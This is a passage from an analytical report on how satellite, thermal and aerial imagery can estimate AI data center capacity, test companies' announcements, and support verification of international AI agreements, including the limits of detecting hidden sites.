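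Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of each building's power, some from official figures and others from cooling units and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. This much evidence is usually available for American sites because operators need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints. A state trying to conceal its computing capacity would publish far less.

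Epoch estimates that data centers draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because some chips are idle or under maintenance. Counting a site's fans cannot show whether its power draw is above or below that range.

### How much of the world Epoch covers

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its database covered 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites for mid-September 2026. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Its latest totals are 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

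The coverage figure is uncertain because Epoch estimates both the capacity of the sites and the worldwide total, which it derives from chip sales. The figure is also not a detection rate, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the remaining 54 percent may therefore be at publicly known sites. Some of it is probably in the many data centers below 100 MW, which get less news coverage and are easier to overlook.

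### Horinger and Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has three groups of almost identical three-story buildings there. In the northern group, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the one beside it has no visible cooling equipment. Roofs in the southern group have many more towers and chillers. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They could tell the similar buildings apart only because the cooling equipment was outdoors, which it rarely is at centrifuge halls.

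Four buildings in the southern and western groups looked complete and had dense cooling. The model estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers this to about 216 MW because only about 76 percent of the server racks in the surrounding development area are reportedly occupied. Three of the buildings, which account for 170 MW of the lower total, were running by August. Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than the area's average, and satellite images cannot show which.

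The researchers looked at the fans to tell whether a building was running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color and leaves colored ghosts in the image. They saw these ghosts at Building 1 in June 2025, Building 4 in May 2026 and Building 5 in August 2026. Cars were also parked outside Building 4.

In March 2026, vapor was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not above Building 4's, where a crane was still standing. Weather probably doesn't explain the difference, because it was much the same at both buildings. Moving fans, like the pumps at Yongbyon's light-water reactor, show only that the cooling system is on. Operators could be testing it before they have installed all the chips.

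Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's chip sales that the three working buildings at Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. By late November, Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's figure to about 5.5 percent.

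The uncertainty in Horinger's computing capacity does not threaten the main conclusion, since even the top of the interval is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's. But the images show only part of this gap. Horinger has about 14 percent of Colossus 2's IT power capacity. The rest of the gap comes from Epoch's estimate that Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt, which depends on what Epoch believes about the chips. If Huawei had secretly filled the buildings with the latest Nvidia chips, the images would have been the same, but Horinger would have had more than twice as much computing capacity.

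Horinger is also not certain to be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye name two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. The gap may be larger for one of them, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50 percent more than Horinger. That would still be only about 8 percent of Colossus 2.

### Announcements compared with images

Companies have reasons to exaggerate how far along a data center is, and satellite images can often reveal when they do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's statements with images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the developer, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each on 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 watts per square meter, the same as in the example above.

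| Khazna's statement | What images showed |
|---|---|
| October 2024: work has begun | Disturbed ground and a site outline on 14 October, the day before the announcement |
| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | Steelwork still unfinished or only nearing completion on 22 August 2025 |
| April 2025: steel structures complete | Foundations unfinished on 3 April; steelwork still going up from May to August |
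| April 2025: first phase due in December 2026 | Roof well advanced by 13 November 2025, consistent with the new date |

The first statement was accurate, and even a free 10 m image could confirm it. The claim about the steel was almost certainly wrong if Khazna meant the frame of the whole building. The 3 April image is not enough evidence on its own, because it was taken 18 days before the press release, but images from May onward show that much of the work was still to come. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The original opening date was ambitious, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build and Khazna had allowed 15.

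The Federation also looked at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built inside a former appliance factory. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI would receive an additional 150 MW, which supports the inference. But this comparison works only if somebody has already disclosed the capacity of a similar substation.

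Estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise. The Federation reports that Epoch's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, wide enough to fit almost any large data center, against a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives 340 MW. That roughly agrees with the figure of more than 300 MW that the AI company Anthropic gave in May 2026, when it announced that it would rent the whole site. The agreement does little to validate the cooling model, because Epoch also used the chip numbers that Musk had disclosed.

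In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch's satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, Tom's Hardware reported. Even if the true capacity were twice that, the largest error Epoch considers possible, it would be only 700 MW. Epoch now thinks that only 239 MW of IT power was in operation that month and that the site reached 946 MW in mid-June, which would make Musk's announcement about five months early. The method is most useful in cases like this, where an analyst can reject a claim of 1,000 MW without knowing whether the true figure is 250 or 400 MW.

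The Federation considers optical images better for tracking construction than for monitoring a finished site, which changes little from month to month. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of servers will stand, though such pictures misled 38 North at Kangson.

### Gas turbines over Memphis

The clearest heat measurement at an AI data center so far came from an airplane. xAI had brought gas turbines to Colossus 1 to generate electricity before the site had a full grid connection. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, obtained aerial photographs showing 35 of them. Local officials said xAI was operating only 15. The group's *Musk’s xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) reports that thermal images showed nearly all 35 running.

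According to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*, a photographer took the images with a handheld thermal camera. The NAACP, a civil rights group, dates them to April and says that nearly all the turbines were giving off significant heat. The count was 33, according to a report in *The Guardian* that the software developer Simon Willison cited on his blog. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee also refers to more than 30 running turbines, but it relies on thermal imagery from the same month, so this is probably not a second measurement.

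The law center was preparing to challenge xAI and had an interest in a high count, but the evidence is strong. A working gas turbine releases exhaust at several hundred degrees into the open air, where no roof hides the heat, and sunlight could not produce the same reading. A turbine that had stopped shortly before the flight might still have been warm, but the officials could be right only if at least 18 of the 33 hot turbines were idle, which is hard to believe. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) confirms that turbines had been powering the site until it began receiving 150 MW from the grid on 1 May.

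The images did not measure how much electricity the turbines produced, and the number of turbines is a poor guide to output. The NAACP notes that xAI later removed some smaller turbines and installed three larger ones, so the count could fall without much loss of output. The Federation counted 12 turbines in October 2025, below the 15 that xAI's permit allowed by then.

Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how its journalists repeated the method with a drone at xAI's turbine site in Southaven, Mississippi. They found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines in use, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both Floodlight and the law center. Epoch also sometimes uses thermal drone footage to judge when a data center has started up. Inspectors could do the same only where the government allows them to fly drones.

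### Data centers in satellite thermal images

Satellites have produced much weaker heat evidence. In Landsat 8 thermal images from January to June 2022, the QTS Atlanta 1 data center in Georgia looks warmer than the buildings around it. One would expect this of a working data center seen with Landsat's coarse pixels, but nobody has published a comparison with images taken while the computers were off. Sunlight could account for some of the warmth, as at Portsmouth. The Atlanta images therefore show that a known data center can stand out, but not that Landsat images can be used to tell whether it is running.

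SatVu's HotSat-1 took a much sharper image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. A cryptocurrency mine is a data center whose computers do the calculations behind a currency such as bitcoin, and it discards heat in similar ways to other data centers. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) uses the image to show that individual substation units and cooling equipment appear as separate warm objects. This measured result supports looking at the equipment instead of the roof.

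SatVu makes much stronger claims to investors. It says its satellites can detect when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and can reveal "exactly which" electrical units are under load. One of its executives also said in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* that thermal images show something of what is happening underneath the structure. SatVu has not published a dated series of images from a site starting up, or power records to compare with the Rockdale image. The Federation, which does not sell thermal sensors, lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research.

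Detecting a start-up is the most plausible of these claims. Chillers that have never run should be close to air temperature, so images from before and after the opening should differ clearly. But operators test their cooling systems before the chips arrive, sometimes with electric heaters in place of servers, and an analyst could not tell such a test from normal operation using a single image of warm chillers. The company also says its monitoring works "regardless of weather", which is wrong because thermal cameras cannot see through thick cloud.

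Measuring the load is harder because the heat leaving an air-cooled unit depends on how much air passes through it as well as how warm that air is. If the computers use half as much power and the operator halves the airflow, the air comes out just as warm. The unit could look nearly the same in a thermal image at 50 MW as at 100 MW.

Rockdale would be a good place to test SatVu's claims because bitcoin mines in Texas often switch off for a few hours when electricity is expensive. Several night images with the mine running and several with it off, matched to its metered power, would give analysts the error rates they still lack for data centers.

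## Searching for undeclared data centers

Epoch AI usually knows roughly where to look for a data center, because companies announce large sites and local officials publish permits. When it can't find a site in satellite images, it searches permits and other documents for a more precise address. A state that broke an agreement to limit AI would try to avoid leaving such public records. Other governments would then have to pick out the site from all the other large buildings in the country.

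### What proposals expect of satellites

Most of the agreements researchers have proposed would limit training, in which developers create an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to check such a limit, including remote sensing, which a government can use without the other side's consent. The paper calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because the heat from computing hardware is hard to mask.

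A data center's heat is hard to get rid of, but the operator has some choice about where it comes out. Nearly all of it leaves through cooling equipment, which doesn't have to be next to the computers. Wasil and colleagues list two ways to evade infrared sensors: building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. The Soviet Union released the heat from its first plutonium reactors into a lake.

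Later proposals rely less on satellites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that governments could have both visual and infrared monitoring working within a year, but doubted that either would distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They preferred tracking advanced chips, which only a few companies make, to trying to detect secret buildings. Several small data centers can also share one training run, so finding the large buildings might not be enough.

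*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and the other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite imagery as a "less robust" supplement to these layers, most useful when inspectors can follow up on a suspicious site.

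Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight verification proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found satellite surveillance in six. They divide verification into three tasks: preventing the misuse of declared chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing, because smaller sites are harder to find and could fit in more buildings.

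Nuclear inspectors also have difficulty finding undeclared sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they regularly measure declared material and watch declared plants, but for undeclared sites they depend on their own limited information and voluntary tips from intelligence agencies. For example, American analysts found Syria's reactor after other intelligence indicated which region to search.

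### The 10 MW detection floor

Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW, which they equate with about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and might miss smaller ones. The 10 MW threshold comes from a single source, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data center. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

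These results leave open a detection limit anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, because the largest site that the program missed was 3.2 MW and the sample had none between those sizes. The program found every site above 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many there were. With no misses, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate would be 14 percent for 20 sites and 3 percent for 100. They acknowledge that they rely on one analysis, which shows that satellites can detect sites on the scale of 10 MW but not how small a site they could find.

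They also have a physical argument, based on the equipment that sites of different sizes usually need.

| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43 percent of US commercial buildings above 18,500 m², 3 percent of smaller ones |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
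| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

Satellites should be able to recognize a typical 10 MW site, because a building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters and a row of cooling towers beside it would look odd. An operator could make the site harder to recognize by choosing different equipment. The roughly 120 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 in Memphis had a capacity of about 200 MW, so six such chillers could cool a 10 MW site, and a large hospital might have as many. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside. An operator could also put the computers in part of a much larger building, where cooling towers would be normal.

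The detection floor is even less certain when owners try to hide their data centers. Clymer could test the program only on data centers he already knew about, and their owners probably had little reason to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that satellites and other methods could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

A 10 MW data center would not be easy to find by its heat alone. Yongbyon's 5 MWe reactor produces about 25 MWt, two and a half times as much heat, yet monthly Landsat images gave a strong signal in only about a third of the months when a reactor there was presumably running, even though analysts know exactly where it is. Sharper thermal images could show a 10 MW data center's chillers as warm spots, but they would also show chillers on other buildings, such as hospitals.

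More computing also fits below a floor measured in megawatts with each generation of chips. At Epoch's rates, 10 MW of B200 chips can do about 60 percent more computing than 10 MW of H100s, with the same heat output.

Whether a 10 MW floor is good enough depends on what an agreement forbids. Most rules are based on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. A site with 10,000 H100s would then perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. The table shows how long such a site would take to reach four limits, three of which are listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026).

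| Limit on one training run | Where it appears | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | Proposed international ban | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ | California law, which requires transparency | 9 to 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | Strictest limit in two other international proposals | 8 years |

Satellites that found every site above 10 MW would be very useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs, because a smaller site would take most of a decade to exceed it. They would be of little use for enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the proposal with that limit would require states to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s, and a 10 MW site is over 600 times larger than that.

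### A thousand suspects

A search needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, because almost none of a country's buildings are undeclared data centers. Suppose software screens 100,000 large buildings, ten of which are undeclared AI data centers, and flags all ten along with 1 percent of the others. About 1,000 of the flagged buildings would be false alarms, and only about one in a hundred would be an undeclared data center. Inspectors visiting two sites a week would need almost ten years to check them all.

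The 1 percent false alarm rate is an assumption, since Koopmanschap and Barten don't report a rate for Clymer's program. Analysts could lower the rate by making the software stricter. At 0.1 percent there would be about 100 false suspects, which would take a year to inspect, but stricter software would probably also miss some of the ten real sites.

Electricity records could shorten the list, because data centers use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. If the records cleared 90 percent of the false suspects, 100 would remain. This calculation assumes that visual detection and power monitoring are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten say they are. But a building that looks like a data center because it has many chillers is also more likely than most to use a lot of power around the clock, so the records might clear far fewer than 90 percent.

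Bitcoin mines are the clearest example, because they have outdoor cooling equipment and large electrical loads and could easily fail both tests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. SatVu (2025) published its thermal image of the bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, under a headline describing the site as a "major U.S. data centre". That is accurate, but the heat reveals little about the kind of computing. Aluminum smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power, although many look quite different from above.

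Ordinary data centers also cause false alarms. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, put the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide and probably left out many in China. The Federation of American Scientists notes that no complete public list of data centers exists. An agreement could require states to declare them all, and analysts could then exclude those sites from the search. Inspectors would still have to visit some, since a state could install AI chips in a data center it had declared for other work.

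Analysts could also use old satellite images to narrow the search. A hidden site for modern AI chips would probably need new cooling equipment or a larger power supply, even in an old building. If only one large building in 20 had changed in this way since 2022, analysts could screen 5,000 buildings instead of 100,000. At the same 1 percent false-positive rate, they would get about 50 false suspects. But the rate would probably be higher in this group, because buildings with new chillers are the most easily mistaken for data centers.

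### Underground sites

A data center is much harder to bury than a centrifuge plant because it gives off much more heat. If the cooling air warmed by 10°C, a 10 MW site would need about 800 cubic meters of air per second, roughly 50 times as much as a centrifuge plant with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Water could carry the same heat at a quarter of a cubic meter per second, but the operator would need a river, a lake or a cooling system to absorb the heat. Analysts could look for air vents and water pipes as well as the usual signs of tunneling.

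A data center's heat is hardest to notice at a site that already releases a lot of heat. Wasil and colleagues note that a state might place a data center at a power station. A station that generates 1,000 MWe typically discards 1,000 to 2,000 MW of heat, so another 10 MW from a data center would add 1 percent or less. A thermal image of the station's cooling water would not reveal the data center, though new buildings or equipment could still attract attention.

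Ground sensors might detect vibrations from the fans and compressors of a buried site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone has to place the sensors near the site.

### Underwater sites

Some companies have cooled servers by sinking them in the sea. Microsoft kept a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs small commercial sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a far larger underwater data center, with computing capacity equal to 100,000 H100s and a power draw of 150 to 200 MW.

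They conclude that thermal satellites would probably miss the data center's heat in most open coastal waters. Currents would dilute the heat until the sea surface warmed by less than its natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable waters. In calm water the surface could warm by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be easier to detect. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear power station for up to 100 km, but that station, which can generate about 5,900 MWe, releases roughly twice as much heat as the data center would and releases it at the surface.

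SatVu's sharper HotSat-2 images may not help find warm patches in the sea, because the camera may not be sensitive enough. The World Meteorological Organization lists the sensitivity of the first HotSat camera only as better than 2°C, so a patch half a degree warmer than its surroundings could be lost in the noise. Teague and colleagues doubt the images would help for a different reason, which is that the satellite lacks the paired thermal bands needed to measure the sea's absolute temperature. That is a smaller problem, because an analyst searching for a warm patch needs only the temperature difference between neighboring areas of water.

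Satellites are more likely to detect an underwater data center while it is being built. The site would need large pressure-resistant containers and a power cable from shore. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and fewer can lay heavy power cables. Analysts can track these ships by their radio transponders and search radar images for any that turn their transponders off. This method would not reveal a site finished before monitoring began.

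Repairs could also reveal an underwater data center. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have an interruption every half hour. The operator would have to send ships or install many spare parts in advance. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underwater site a less likely way to cheat than an underground one or a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building. Their argument is convincing for training runs that need constant repairs, but less so for computing that can tolerate many failed machines.

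### Many small sites

A state could also avoid needing a large site by spreading training over many small groups of chips connected by the internet. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors strict limits on AI development, studied this approach. He accepts that the largest data centers are too big to hide. But each of the small sites could fit in an ordinary building, and he concludes that thermal and electrical monitoring would not detect them.

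Rahman's simulation suggests that this method works but becomes very inefficient for large models. He estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $3.8 billion for one of 10²⁶, which is more than 100 times the cost for ten times the computing. The larger run would also produce a model only about as good as one trained in the usual way with a fifth as many operations. These estimates extrapolate from smaller experiments, and better methods could lower the costs.

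MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that people would expose such a network even if satellites could not. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, so the organizers could never be sure that nobody would talk. This argument is strong against the largest secret networks but weaker for a run of 10²⁵ operations, which takes only a few dozen sites in Rahman's simulation. A small team could maintain those, and an intelligence service already knows how to keep a project of that size secret.

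### Data centers and weapons plants compared

Large data centers are easier to find than most weapons plants, but satellite images reveal less about what they are for.

| Feature | Small plutonium reactor | Centrifuge plant | Large AI data center | Small computing site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | About 25 MW | 0.2 MW or less | 100 MW or more | 0.1 MW for 100 H100s |
| Distinctive shape | Stack, cooling tower or water outfall | Long hall, much like a factory | Rows of cooling units, generators and a substation | None |
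| Innocent lookalikes | Research reactors and some industrial plants | Many factories and warehouses | Bitcoin mines and other data centers | Millions of commercial buildings |
| Moving the equipment | Impractical once the reactor has run | Possible by truck | Chips can go by truck, but not the cooling and power supply | Easy |
| What operation reveals | The reactor is producing plutonium | Little, and not the level of enrichment | Computers are working, but not on what | Almost nothing |

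A 100 MW data center would be much harder to overlook than the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon was, unless the operator worked hard to hide it. Small data centers, however, would be easier to overlook than a centrifuge plant. A state needs thousands of centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium at a useful rate, and it usually puts them in a few halls. Computing is easier to divide among small sites, although Rahman's cost figures show that doing so adds considerable expense.

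The chips are also easy to move. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 chips with their servers weigh roughly 160 metric tons and would fit in about a dozen trucks. Satellites could easily miss such a convoy, as they have missed shipments at enrichment plants. But the chips need a building with enough power and cooling, and preparing one takes much longer than moving the chips.

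The greatest difference between reactors and data centers is that heat reveals less about what a data center is used for. A reactor that runs on uranium makes plutonium whatever its purpose, so evidence that it is operating bears directly on what a nuclear agreement controls. In a data center, the same chips can train a prohibited model, answer questions from the public or forecast the weather, and give off similar heat. Power use does vary between tasks, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify a task that way if a state was trying to disguise it. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much they use it.

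Inspectors also find less evidence of past work at a data center than at a plutonium facility. Radioactive decay left a record of North Korea's earlier plutonium campaigns, but chips keep no comparable record of finished work unless someone has arranged to log it. A bomb's worth of plutonium also has to be stored somewhere, while the operator of a data center can copy a trained model's files elsewhere before inspectors arrive.

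War on the Rocks calls computing "moderately transparent" because data centers and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could then compel operators to hand over usage logs. The article draws a parallel with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions, which would have required intrusive checks. An agreement limited to what satellites can verify would similarly leave out small sites and any rule about what a data center computes.

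### Narrowing the search

Supporters of verification can reply that chip records could first show whether there is anything large to look for, so nobody would have to screen 100,000 buildings with satellites alone. If all but 3,000 of the world's AI chips were accounted for, no hidden site could have 10,000. Such records are feasible for new chips because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need.

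Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's estimate that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to fill 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. Even a 1 percent error in the total would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 such sites. MIRI proposes that states bring nearly all existing chips into monitored locations when an agreement begins, but they would have to bring in well over 99 percent to rule out a site at the 10 MW floor.

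Customs and financial records could help locate missing chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that exceed what a region's declared data centers need. If such records pointed to a province with 5 percent of the 1,000 suspect buildings, inspectors would have about 50 to consider, and electricity records might rule out some of them.

A state can withhold its electricity records or generate power off the grid, but generating power produces more heat. A gas turbine that turns 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity releases about 19 MW of waste heat to supply a 10 MW data center. Much of that heat leaves as very hot exhaust, which the thermal camera over Memphis detected easily. Solar panels and batteries would avoid the exhaust, but enough panels to run a 10 MW site around the clock would cover well over half a square kilometer.

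Only an inspection can show what is inside a building. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a suspected site. Speed would matter more than it did for nuclear plants, because the operator of a data center could quickly truck away every chip and leave only the hall and its unusually large chillers. By contrast, North Korea could not have removed the tunnels at Kumchang-ri before the Americans arrived. Satellites could watch the data center between the demand and the visit, using radar at night and under cloud, but they might miss the trucks between passes.
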